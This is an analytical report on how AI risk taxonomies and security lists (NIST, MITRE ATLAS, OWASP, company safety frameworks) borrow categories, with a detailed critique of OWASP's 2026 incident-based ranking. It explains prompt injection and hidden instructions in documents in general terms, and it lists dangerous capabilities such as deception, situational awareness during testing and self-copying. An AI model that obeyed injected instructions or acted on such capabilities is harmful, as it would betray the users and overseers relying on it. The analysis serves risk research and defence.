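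*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post co-written by Jess Whittlestone, says that most of its points draw directly on earlier work by Zwetsloot and Dafoe. It also shares the phrase "misses a great deal" with the 2019 article, which uses it to object to the usual division of AI risks.

The link to the International AI Safety Report is much less certain. A large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio writes this report for governments. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two match misuse and accidents, but those were common categories before 2019. "Systemic" resembles "structural" but could have come from elsewhere, such as Maham and Küspert's 2023 map of general-purpose AI risks, which already had "unreliability, misuse and systemic risks" in its title.

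The contents match only in part. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 article mentions monopolies and the displacement of workers, and the Repository's team coded both the 2024 interim version and the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report as covering concentrated power and inequality. But competition between countries and companies is central to the article, and the team found no risk in either version of the report that belonged under competitive dynamics. The report's categories may have come from the article, but similar headings are weak evidence that they did.

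Of the company documents, Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on the safety of artificial general intelligence is the most likely to have borrowed its categories, which are misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It probably did, because it uses the distinctive word "structural" and Dafoe, who had joined the company, is one of its authors. The list from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which covers misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, may have come from any of these sources or none of them.

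When a taxonomy lists structural risks and accidents as separate categories, it loses information, because whoever files the Uber crash has to pick one. The Repository's causal scheme creates a similar difficulty by classifying risks according to whether a human or an AI system causes them. The coders put 21% of risks under "other", which includes interactions between the two. They attributed 65% of the entries on competitive dynamics to humans, which is true in a sense but hides the possibility that no single participant can stop a race.

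### How citation creates authority

A category that appears in paper after paper can look well established even if nobody has added evidence for it. The neurologist Steven Greenberg studied this process in 2009, using the claim that a protein called beta amyloid injures the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. He mapped 242 papers and the 675 citations through which the claim had spread.

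The claim gained authority in several ways. Authors tended to cite papers that supported it and neglect those that weakened it. Papers with no relevant data of their own repeated it, which Greenberg calls amplification. Some authors presented a hypothesis as a fact and justified the change only with a citation.

*Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* reports a similar pattern in the reference lists of 51 follow-up studies on surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Supporters of the operation cited one another heavily, while an article by Åberg and colleagues that questioned its effectiveness received two citations.

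Amplification is plausible in AI risk lists because many of them are compilations. Of the 65 documents then in the Repository, Slattery and colleagues counted 20 that mainly used a narrative review or survey of existing literature, and seven systematic reviews. Another 25 did not describe their method in any detail.

Citation bias is a less obvious problem for these lists. Experiments could contradict the muscle-disease claim, so there were unfavourable results to neglect. An entry in a risk list usually claims only that a harm is possible, which is hard to refute. Few papers try to show that a category does not belong, and a compiler searching for risks will find far more reasons to add entries than to remove them.

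A milder version of this change from hypothesis to fact occurred in the Weidinger lineage. The 2022 taxonomy labelled each risk as observed or anticipated. Of the 20 risks that the Repository's notes reproduce from it, ten were observed and ten anticipated. A model leaking private information was an observed risk, while a model correctly inferring it was an anticipated one. The Repository combined these two in one entry, and its later versions have no such labels, so a reader who sees only those versions cannot tell which categories began as forecasts. The Repository does not claim that every risk has occurred, and some of the forecasts, such as AI-assisted fraud, have since come true.

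Plain mistakes also enter when one document summarises another. *MyCites* describes how Todd and colleagues checked 306 citations in ecology. In 7.2% of them, the cited article did not support the claim at all, and in a further 11.1% it could also be interpreted in other ways, including the opposite way.

Such summaries have also misdescribed the Repository itself. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, lists seven domains that differ from the real ones. Its list omits malicious actors, a domain that 73% of the Repository's documents cover. It also lists the OECD's AI Principles, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act among the 43 taxonomies in the first edition, which included none of them. Someone who relied on this summary would wrongly believe that the Repository rested partly on laws and official standards, and might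 for that reason treat its agreement with the EU AI Act as unsurprising or as no evidence.

*RiskNet* (2026), a dataset of AI incidents from news reports, credits the taxonomy to the MIT Media Lab and gives it 25 subdomains. The taxonomy comes from MIT FutureTech and has 24. These errors are trivial, but the dataset's causal scheme also leaves out the "other" options, which could affect results. Every incident must be classified as caused by a human or an AI, as intentional or unintentional, and as arising before or after deployment. If a person and an AI system both contributed to an incident, it has to be assigned to one of them.

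One possible remedy is to cite claims instead of whole papers. *Micropublications* proposes a data format that links each scientific claim to the evidence and methods behind it. If AI risk lists used this format, a reader could trace a category back through its citations to see whether it came from an incident, an experiment, or another list.

### Word-for-word copying

Copying is most extensive where documents have to mention risks but few people check the content. Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, usually with a "model card" that describes what a model does and where it may fail. Rao and colleagues collected all 461,181 model cards on the site in July 2024. They searched for sections on topics such as limitations, bias, misuse and safety, and found them in 64,116 cards, or 14%. Of these sections, 96% were exact duplicates of others, leaving 2,672 distinct texts.

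About 85% of the cards with a risk section had no substantive information about risk in it, and these cards account for most of the duplication. In 52,983 cases, the developer had left the site's template unfilled, and nearly all the others in this group only referred the reader to another card. Developers who left the template unfilled wrote nothing about risk, so it would be wrong to count these cards as tens of thousands of endorsements of the same categories.

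That leaves 9,668 cards with real content. They contained at most 2,672 distinct texts, so at least 6,996 of them, or 72%, repeated another card word for word. Some of this copying was probably justified. A developer who uploads a compressed version of someone else's model can expect it to have much the same faults, so copying the warning is more useful than leaving it out.

Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 37,401 mentions of risks from the 9,668 cards. After they removed duplicates and near-duplicates, partly by hand, 2,863 distinct risks remained, so each had appeared about 13 times on average. These totals are approximate, because GPT-4o's output agreed with human readers on 90% of a sample of 50 cards. The researchers then compared the distinct risks with recorded incidents. Counting every copy would have made that comparison misleading.

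In a snapshot from October 2022, 95% of the risk sections were already exact duplicates. By July 2024, the number of cards had grown more than fourteenfold, but the share with any risk section had fallen from 17% to 14%.

Listed companies have a different reason to use standard wording. In the United States, they must tell investors about the main risks to their business, and lawyers often prefer broad language that will cover whatever goes wrong. A warning that AI may produce inaccurate or harmful results covers almost any incident, and a company can repeat it each year without learning anything from those incidents.

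### The case for reuse

Reusing categories saves effort. Slattery and colleagues point out that a team reaches a coherent scheme faster by starting from an existing one than by sorting hundreds of separate risks from scratch. A team that invents new categories also has to explain how they relate to the old ones.

Shared categories also make findings comparable. Rao and colleagues could compare developers' concerns with researchers' concerns and recorded incidents only because they sorted all three with the same taxonomies. To test their method, they had GPT-4o sort the risks that the Repository's team had already sorted by hand, and the domains matched 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches involved risks that fit more than one domain, such as AI-generated content that spreads both false information and bias.

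If papers don't reuse each other's categories, regulators may end up with documents that nobody can search. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to record and share information about risks. Golpayegani and colleagues observe that most AI risk taxonomies exist only as text in research papers, which makes it hard for one organisation's software to read another's records. They built a machine-readable vocabulary from the Act and international standards, then merged it into an existing vocabulary for data protection to encourage reuse and support compliance with several regulations at once.

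Comparability does not require everyone to use a single list. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between definitions and taxonomies. Conflicting definitions of an "incident" cause trouble, because a legal definition determines what a company has to report. Several taxonomies can coexist, however, since one may sort incidents by what went wrong and another by who suffered. The AI Incident Database offers several, including the Repository's, although nobody has yet applied any of them to the whole collection.

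Some of those taxonomies originated outside the Weidinger line. Golpayegani and colleagues note that many general schemes grew out of labelling incidents. CSET developed its harm framework this way, with categories such as harm to physical health or safety, financial loss and violations of human rights. These categories are quite unlike the Repository's seven domains, partly because CSET's framework sorts only by the damage done. When a scheme built from incidents and one built from literature identify the same problem, their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two schemes derived from the same paper.

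The benefits of reuse depend on keeping the categories fixed, which becomes harder as the technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy that sorts incidents by technical method and dates from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other". Revising the categories would make them informative again but would break the comparison with earlier years.

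## Security lists, and what happened when one was checked against incidents

Security specialists have been listing attacks on machine learning for about twenty years, much longer than most organisations have been listing AI risks. Several of their categories have a traceable history. In 2026 OWASP checked its list of risks to language-model applications against thousands of recorded incidents, which few compilers of risk lists have tried.

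### From spam filters to chatbots

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley sorted attacks on learning systems by three questions:

- Does the attacker tamper with the training data (a causative attack) or only probe the finished system (an exploratory one)?
- Does the attacker have a particular target, or will any error do?
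- Does the attack let something harmful through (a violation of integrity), or cause so many errors that the system becomes useless (a violation of availability)?

The answers combine into eight types of attack. Suppose a spammer sends junk mail full of ordinary words, and the filter learns from it to block ordinary messages. If the spammer does not care whose mail the filter blocks, this is a causative, indiscriminate attack on availability.

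In 2011 Ling Huang and colleagues, a group that included some of the same researchers, added privacy as a third thing an attacker could violate. Their list now matched confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that computer security courses had taught for decades. Any later AI list with these three may have taken them from the Berkeley papers or from security textbooks.

Other researchers renamed causative attacks "poisoning" and used "evasion" for exploratory attacks that make a trained model misclassify an input. NIST used both words in AI 100-2, its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, which it published in January 2024 and revised in March 2025. The taxonomy divides attacks on systems that classify or predict into evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. For generative AI, the 2025 edition covers supply chain attacks, direct prompting attacks and indirect prompt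 injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

A second line of security lists began with the behaviour of hackers. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques intruders use in ordinary computer networks, arranged by the stages of an attack. In October 2020, Microsoft, MITRE and several other organisations published the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which applied the same layout to machine learning. MITRE turned it into a larger public resource, ATLAS, in 2021. ATLAS also includes case studies of real attacks and of exercises by researchers. One covers Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post abuse in 2016.

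The table compares the names that the four lists use for similar problems.

| Problem | Berkeley papers (2006, 2011) | NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP top ten (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupting what a model learns | Causative attack | Poisoning | Poison training data | Data and model poisoning |
| Slipping something past a trained model | Exploratory integrity attack | Evasion | Evade AI model | No separate entry |
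| Extracting private information | Privacy violation | Privacy attacks | Exfiltration via AI inference API | Sensitive information disclosure |
| Making a system unusable | Availability violation | Availability breakdown | Denial of AI service | Unbounded consumption |
| Overriding a model's instructions | None | Direct prompting; indirect prompt injection | LLM prompt injection | Prompt injection |
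| Compromised components | None | Supply chain attacks | AI supply chain compromise | Supply chain |
| Giving a model too much power to act | None | No separate class | No direct equivalent | Excessive agency |
| False output that people or software rely on | None | No separate class | No direct equivalent | Misinformation |

The three later lists all use the word "poisoning", but this shared term is weak evidence of how common poisoning is, because researchers had demonstrated and named the attack before any of the three lists existed.

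Prompt injection could not have come from the Berkeley papers, because the models it exploits did not exist yet. In September 2022 Riley Goodside, an engineer, showed publicly that a user could get OpenAI's GPT-3 to ignore its instructions by telling it to. The programmer Simon Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an old way of inserting malicious commands into a database. OWASP put prompt injection first on its list less than a year later, and MITRE and NIST adopted it too. Anyone with access to a chatbot could repeat the demonstration in minutes, so the three organisations probably included the risk because they could see that it was real. They almost certainly copied the name, though, because it has a single known origin.

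The last two rows appear only in the OWASP list because OWASP lists weaknesses that developers should fix, while NIST and MITRE catalogue what attackers do. A chatbot can mislead someone without any attacker. Evasion is missing from the OWASP list because it mainly concerns classifiers such as malware detectors.

### How practitioners chose the entries

OWASP published its first top ten for language-model applications in August 2023. Nearly 500 people had joined the project, and over 125 of them contributed actively. Members wrote up 43 possible threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Small teams then refined each entry, and the public could comment. The project's founder, Steve Wilson, later told the software security company ReversingLabs that the risks had been purely theoretical when the group first listed them.

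The second edition, dated November 2024 but known as the 2025 edition, came from brainstorming, voting and feedback from people working in the field, according to OWASP (2024). It had two new entries. The first covered leaks of the hidden instructions that developers give a model. Attackers had already exploited this weakness, and many members had asked OWASP to include it. The second covered applications that search a store of documents and pass the results to a model. OWASP added it because members wanted guidance on securing this increasingly common design, which is a sensible reason to include it but provides little evidence of how often such applications fail.

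The voters were probably not independent, since they read the same security news and went to the same conferences. Several hundred votes may therefore carry no more information than a handful of independent ones.

Many of the people involved also have a commercial interest in the subject. Wilson is an executive at Exabeam, a security company, and the project's 11 inaugural sponsors in 2024 included Lakera, HiddenLayer and Prompt Security, which sell protection for AI systems. OWASP describes the project as industry-neutral, and there is no sign that sponsors bought places on the list. Commercial interests are more likely to influence it indirectly, because people who defend against an attack every day tend to think it important, and companies have little reason to promote a risk that no product addresses.

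The format also limits which risks are listed. OWASP has published top-ten lists for web applications since 2003, and its language-model project kept the number, so a new risk can get its own entry only if an old one is removed or merged with another. The document's length is not fixed in the same way, and it grew from 46 pages in the 2025 edition to 122 in the 2026 edition, according to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

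### Crosswalks between security lists

A crosswalk is a table that maps the categories of one framework onto those of another. A company that has organised its security around a NIST framework can use one to find which of its existing measures deal with prompt injection, for example. In the 2025 edition, OWASP put links to other frameworks under each entry. The 2026 edition replaces them with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine frameworks and lists the version of each framework used, as Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains.

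Only four organisations produced the nine frameworks, so they provide weaker corroboration than the number suggests. MITRE produced ATLAS, ATT&CK and CWE, a catalogue of common software weaknesses. NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, wrote one, and OWASP itself wrote the remaining three. In 2024, OWASP also named the other three organisations among its collaborators.

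A row in a crosswalk records someone's judgement that two categories correspond. It doesn't show that two groups found the same problem independently, and it may hide differences in scope. Someone who has to fill in a cell for OWASP's "excessive agency" will probably choose the nearest MITRE technique, even though the technique describes an attacker's action and the OWASP category describes a design flaw.

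Crosswalks also make categories harder to change. Companies use OWASP's numbering in test suites and in the security questionnaires they send to suppliers. Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing AI agents, warns that the identifier LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means unbounded consumption in 2026, so documents that refer to it without a year are now ambiguous. Replacing the ten entries would cause more trouble than reordering them did. OWASP has no legal authority, but Respan observes that auditors and corporate buyers treat its lists as a baseline.

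Some of this material may be reaching formal standards. The OWASP *AI Exchange*, a separate OWASP project, says on its website that it shaped the international AI security standard ISO/IEC 27090 and the draft security standard for the EU AI Act. The claim comes from the project itself, not from the standards bodies, so it needs confirmation. If it is right, a company that finds the same threats in an OWASP guide and in the European standard should count them once.

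### The 2026 edition as a test

On August 3, 2026, OWASP published a third edition, with a ranking based partly on incidents for the first time. According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers, programs that assigned each record to a category. Of the records, 6,639, or 86%, had enough detail to sort. The vote by practitioners counted for three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

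The project's leaders said they gave the vote more weight because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to outweigh the judgment of hundreds of practitioners. They intended the data's quarter of the weight to be enough to move an entry by a tier where opinion and evidence were far apart. OWASP's older list for web applications relies much more on data. For the 2021 edition, OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from test results that companies had contributed and two from a survey. But web security had two decades of testing behind it by then, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that 2026 was the first time his project had enough data to use.

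This table gives the rank of each 2026 entry in all three editions, following Respan's account of which older entries correspond to it.

| Entry in 2026 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 4 | 10 | 6 |
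| Misinformation | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | New in 2025 | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | New in 2025 | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 2 | 5 | 10 |

The rankings by vote and by incidents differed most on two entries. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. Misinformation finished seventh, after ranking near the bottom in the vote and near the top on incidents.

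Both sources supported keeping sensitive information disclosure second and raising excessive agency, which rose from sixth to third. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom to act than its job requires, such as letting an assistant send emails when it only has to summarise them.

The ranking depends on both the weights and how OWASP turned votes and incident counts into scores. The simplest rule would be to average each entry's two ranks, with three quarters of the weight on the vote. Misinformation fits this rule well. If it came ninth in the vote and second in the incidents, its score would be 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 2 = 7.25, close to its final rank.

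OWASP probably did not average the vote and incident ranks. Prompt injection ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the incidents, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure ranked second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have taken first place.

Scores that reflect the size of a lead would explain the result better. Suppose each entry gets up to 100 points from the vote, weighted at 0.75, and up to 100 from the incidents, weighted at 0.25. In an invented example, prompt injection gets 100 and 10, for a total of 77.5, while sensitive information disclosure gets 75 from each, for a total of 75. With these weights, an entry stays ahead of a rival as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incidents. A lead of 34 points in the vote would therefore keep an entry ahead whatever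 its incident score.

This limits what we can learn from the 2026 ranking about the effect of evidence. Excessive agency's rise drew the most discussion, but practitioners seem to have moved it up through their votes alone. The vote and the incidents agree on its position, so removing the incidents would leave it roughly where it is. Misinformation is the clearest case of the incident data changing a result, since the vote alone would have left it near the bottom.

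The vote was not fully independent of the incidents either, because before voting, practitioners had read about many of the failures that ended up in the databases. Agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears, and disagreement is more informative because it shows that voters were not simply repeating the recorded incidents.

Excessive agency, unlike most of the other entries, seems to have been a successful prediction. OWASP listed it in 2023, when most applications were simple chat windows with little power to act. *NTT Data Intellilink's Why Read the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 Now?* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, notes that OWASP added little to the entry's text in the new edition, and concludes that a danger people had already thought of has now appeared in practice. The prediction was an easy one, though, because the entry covers any damaging action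 by a model, whatever made it misbehave, and a developer in 2023 could have guessed that models with more power would do more damage.

### Why so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP attributes the low count for prompt injection to what it calls a defense effect. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the OWASP document: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." On this view, the public count understates the danger.

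The reasoning is sound in principle. A count of incidents measures the harm that remains after people have defended themselves. Measles, for example, is rare where most children are vaccinated, but it would spread again if officials took the low count as a reason to stop vaccinating. Someone deciding what to defend against also needs to know how much harm there would be without defenses, and practitioners may be a better source for that than an incident database.

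Other parts of OWASP's guidance make it harder to accept that defences explain the low count. The 2026 edition tells developers to assume that attackers will fool the model, because there is no reliable way to prevent it. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route of attack.

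OWASP could answer that the useful defences are outside the model. An attacker who fools an email assistant may still achieve nothing, because the assistant has no permission to send anything. But the rise of excessive agency counts against this answer, since OWASP itself says that many developers give models too much power and that the damage is occurring there. The two claims could both be true if careful companies block injections and careless ones suffer the incidents, but then the careless companies should still be producing plenty of recorded injections.

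Citing the defense effect can also make an entry's rank impossible to disprove. If a high incident count is taken as evidence that a risk is serious, and a low count as evidence that defenses against a serious risk are working, no count could move prompt injection down. OWASP could have applied the same reasoning to other entries with low counts, but did not. A fair test would specify in advance how few incidents, and under what conditions, would lower an entry's rank.

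Prompt injections may also succeed without ever being recorded in vulnerability databases. The best-known database, CVE, gives identifiers to publicly known software flaws, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database builds on it. *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)* (2015), from the rival database OSVDB, criticised a news report that relied on the government database to claim that SQL injection flaws had surged to a three-year high. It objected that CVE does not promise to cover every public disclosure. The count for one type of flaw may therefore rise or fall because of changes in what the database collects.

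Prompt injection fits especially poorly in such databases, which work best for a specific mistake in a specific product that the vendor can correct in the next version. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that prompt injection comes from the architecture of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. The same model may be vulnerable in thousands of products at once, and no update fully removes the vulnerability. If an injection succeeds against a company's customer-service bot, the company might adjust the bot's instructions without filing a report.

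A third explanation is that the categories overlap. Prompt injection is a method of attack, and the damage it causes often falls under another entry. If an attacker's hidden instructions make an assistant email out a customer list, the event involves prompt injection, excessive agency and sensitive information disclosure. A classifier that assigns only one category might choose disclosure, because the leak is what the victim noticed and reported. Prompt injection could then cause many of the incidents counted under the other two categories while having few of its own.

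Each of these explanations could produce the same count. Suppose attackers make 1,000 serious attempts at prompt injection. If defences stop all but 50 and databases record a fifth of those, the count will be 10. If 250 succeed and databases record 4% of them, the count will also be 10, though the harm is five times greater. The count will again be 10 if databases record a fifth of the 250 but classifiers file 40 of those 50 incidents under other entries.

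OWASP's comparison used incidents for the first time in 2026, so there was no earlier count to show whether successful prompt injections in live systems were declining. Citadelo, which sells security testing, therefore goes beyond the evidence when it calls them increasingly rare.

Several kinds of data would help separate the explanations:

- **Results from comparable systems with strong and weak defences.** If OWASP is right, weakly defended systems should suffer far more successful injections. If under-recording is the main reason, the public count will be low for both groups, while private logs show many successes even at well-defended companies.
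- **The overlap between private and public records.** If companies' own logs contained 200 injections and public databases included 10 of them, the databases would be catching about 5%. The same check on other categories is essential, because a database that missed 95% of everything would still rank the categories correctly.
- **More than one label for each incident.** Recording the method of attack separately from the damage would show how many leaks and harmful actions began with an injection. This could be done with the records OWASP already has, at least where they describe the cause.

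Mandatory reporting might also provide evidence. Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report, within 24 hours, flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. A jump in reported prompt injections, without a similar jump in attacks, would suggest that companies had been keeping them secret. However, Constantin (2026) points out in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* that the law covers products, not how companies deploy agents. Many injections succeed because of deployment choices, so the new reports may miss them.

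### What counted as an incident

The misinformation result needs similar care because it depends on which databases OWASP combined. Vulnerability databases mostly contain flaws, and many of these are hazards rather than incidents because researchers found them before anyone exploited them. AI harm databases contain events, often taken from news reports, which have their own biases. A case where a chatbot invents a legal precedent belongs in a harm database but would rarely qualify for a vulnerability database.

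Misinformation could therefore rank high partly because OWASP included a harm database. With more vulnerability records and fewer harm records, it would probably have ranked lower. OWASP's preferred explanation is that false output now does more damage because software acts on it. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. OWASP's explanation is plausible, but the count mixes vulnerability and harm records, so it cannot show how much of the high rank comes from such cases.

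A category's breadth also affects its count. OWASP widened several entries in 2026. Improper output handling, in which software uses a model's output without checking it, now includes insecure code written by AI assistants, but it still fell to last place. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, attributes the fall to more urgent problems elsewhere and does not think the risk has diminished. Ranks are relative, so an entry can fall while its incidents increase.

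### Categories chosen before the incidents

OWASP sorted the incidents into categories it had already chosen, so the data could change the order of the list much more easily than its contents. All ten entries from 2025 are still there in 2026, though one has a new name and a broader scope. The order changed moderately, with a correlation of 0.65 between the 2025 and 2026 rankings, where 1 would mean no change and 0 no relationship.

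Prompt injection ranked below tenth place on incidents alone, so at least ten other categories must have ranked above it. The published list has only nine other entries, so at least one category with a stronger incident record than prompt injection was either left off or merged into another entry.

In this edition, OWASP usually merged new risks into existing categories. Respan reports that the project put attacks hidden in images and audio under prompt injection, counterfeit model files under supply chain, and the use of fine-tuning to remove a model's safety training under poisoning. OWASP argued that thin new categories would splinter the list for no benefit, and added that the incidents behind these risks were real before they had a category. Merging is a reasonable way to keep a guide usable, and developers who read the full entries will find the new material. But anyone who compares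 only the headings will see the same ten risks and may conclude that nothing new has happened.

Smaller reviews by OWASP work the same way. Claw Times, a news site, describes a round-up of eight major incidents from January to April 2026, in which OWASP matched each one to both its language-model list and a separate list for AI agents. In one, attackers used Anthropic's Claude to look for weaknesses in Mexican government agencies and write code to exploit them. The language-model list covers weaknesses in applications that use AI, so it has no obvious place for an attack that used AI as a tool against ordinary government computers, which would come under misuse in a safety list.

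OWASP could find out how much its categories shape its results by sorting the 7,714 records again without them. *The AI Risk Observatory* used this method on a small scale with mentions of risk in company reports. OWASP's new groups might match the existing entries, which would support the list much better than a vote by people who already knew it. There might also be a large group that no entry describes. The 1,075 records that OWASP could not sort would be worth reading by hand, since a classifier may confuse a report of an unfamiliar kind of failure with one that has too little detail.

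## The risk categories in AI companies' safety frameworks

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish their own lists of risks in frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for testing these models for severe risks and responding to what they find. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the companies name between two and five risks, far fewer than the ten on OWASP's list.

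### How a framework works

A framework starts with a threat model, which describes how an AI model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The company then sets a capability threshold, which specifies what the model would have to be able to do to contribute to that harm. The company tests the model and, if it reaches the threshold, has to put a safeguard in place before going further.

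OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is a recent example. OpenAI set its "Critical" cybersecurity threshold at a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended computer systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model's written reasoning for risky actions. By September 1, it had run more tests and concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

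OpenAI acted before it was sure because such tests are better at ruling out an ability than confirming it. A model that fails basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be able to guide someone through making a weapon, but a model that answers them well may still be unable to do so. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows for this uncertainty by also setting lower "alert thresholds", which should warn the company if a model might reach the dangerous level before its next full assessment.

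Anthropic has loosened the link between thresholds and safeguards. Its first policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next threshold, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

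### From one policy to twelve

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first on September 19 of that year. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit to test their models for severe risks and reduce those they found, and four more have joined since. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to set thresholds but could choose which risks these covered. By December 2025, 12 companies had published frameworks.

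The spread of the format is unusually well documented. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its approach draws on METR's proposal. Google DeepMind cites METR's comparison and the policies of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it wanted to offer an example that others might draw on, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). METR both proposed the format and compares the resulting policies. It has also written example frameworks, which it calls illustrative, and offers to advise companies that are considering a policy, according to its *Published company policies*.

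Companies have adopted some parts of the format more widely than others. METR found that all twelve policies include safeguards for released models, and eleven include measures to prevent theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds. Only eight specify when the company would stop developing a model, which would probably cost the company more money than the other commitments.

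### Nine dangerous capabilities

The categories are harder to trace than the format. A likely source is *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which Toby Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023, four months before Anthropic's policy. The authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes. They listed nine capabilities that could make a model dangerous:

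- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness, such as knowing when someone is testing it
- self-proliferation, such as copying itself onto other computers

Most of these have a close equivalent in at least one company's framework. Weapons acquisition corresponds to biological or CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons, and AI development to automated AI research. OpenAI studies "long-range autonomy", and Google DeepMind added a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" in 2026. Political strategy is the exception, since no company in METR's comparison lists it separately.

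The resemblance makes the paper a plausible common source, but the categories may be older. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 discussed weapons, cyberattacks and influence operations, and described a test of whether the model could copy itself. Researchers from the three companies who worked on the paper may have contributed categories that their colleagues were already using.

The table shows which categories the twelve policies covered in December 2025, based on METR's summary of each. "Partly" means a policy names something narrower or closely related.

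| Company | Biological or CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Magic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly (self-replication) | No |
| Naver | Yes | Not named | No | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
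| G42 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Cohere | No | Partly (malware) | No | No | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly (autonomy) | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Total in full | 11 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

Agreement is therefore strong on two categories and weak on the other three. METR describes automated AI research as one of the most common threat models, but only half of the companies include it.

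Three of the companies had policies before the Seoul summit, and the other nine could read those before writing their own. If the nine had worked out the dangers from scratch, some of them would probably have named a severe risk that the first three had missed. Yet only Cohere and NVIDIA, which were concerned with discrimination and similar problems as well as catastrophes, added clearly new kinds of harm. Naver and xAI list loss of control, but this is close to the risk of autonomous models, which the early policies already covered. Copying would explain why there were so few new categories, but it's also possible that the first three companies had already found the main dangers, or that the format suits only a few kinds of risk.

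### One heading, several thresholds

Companies that share a category often set different thresholds for it. For biological weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives meaningful help to people with a basic technical background who want to create a known threat. Anthropic's comparable threshold also requires that such people could deploy the weapon. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, describes someone with only introductory biology, while Google DeepMind describes the attackers' resources but not their education.

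The companies also use different baselines to measure how much a model helps. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. For its threshold on new kinds of weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing it with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A model that adds a little to what 2023 models could do might therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's.

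"CBRN" is also broader than what companies test. OpenAI uses the term in its 2026 framework but mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. It explains that making a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge, special equipment and hard-to-obtain material, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. Anthropic used the full term in 2025, but its thresholds now cover only chemical and biological weapons.

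### What changed in 2026

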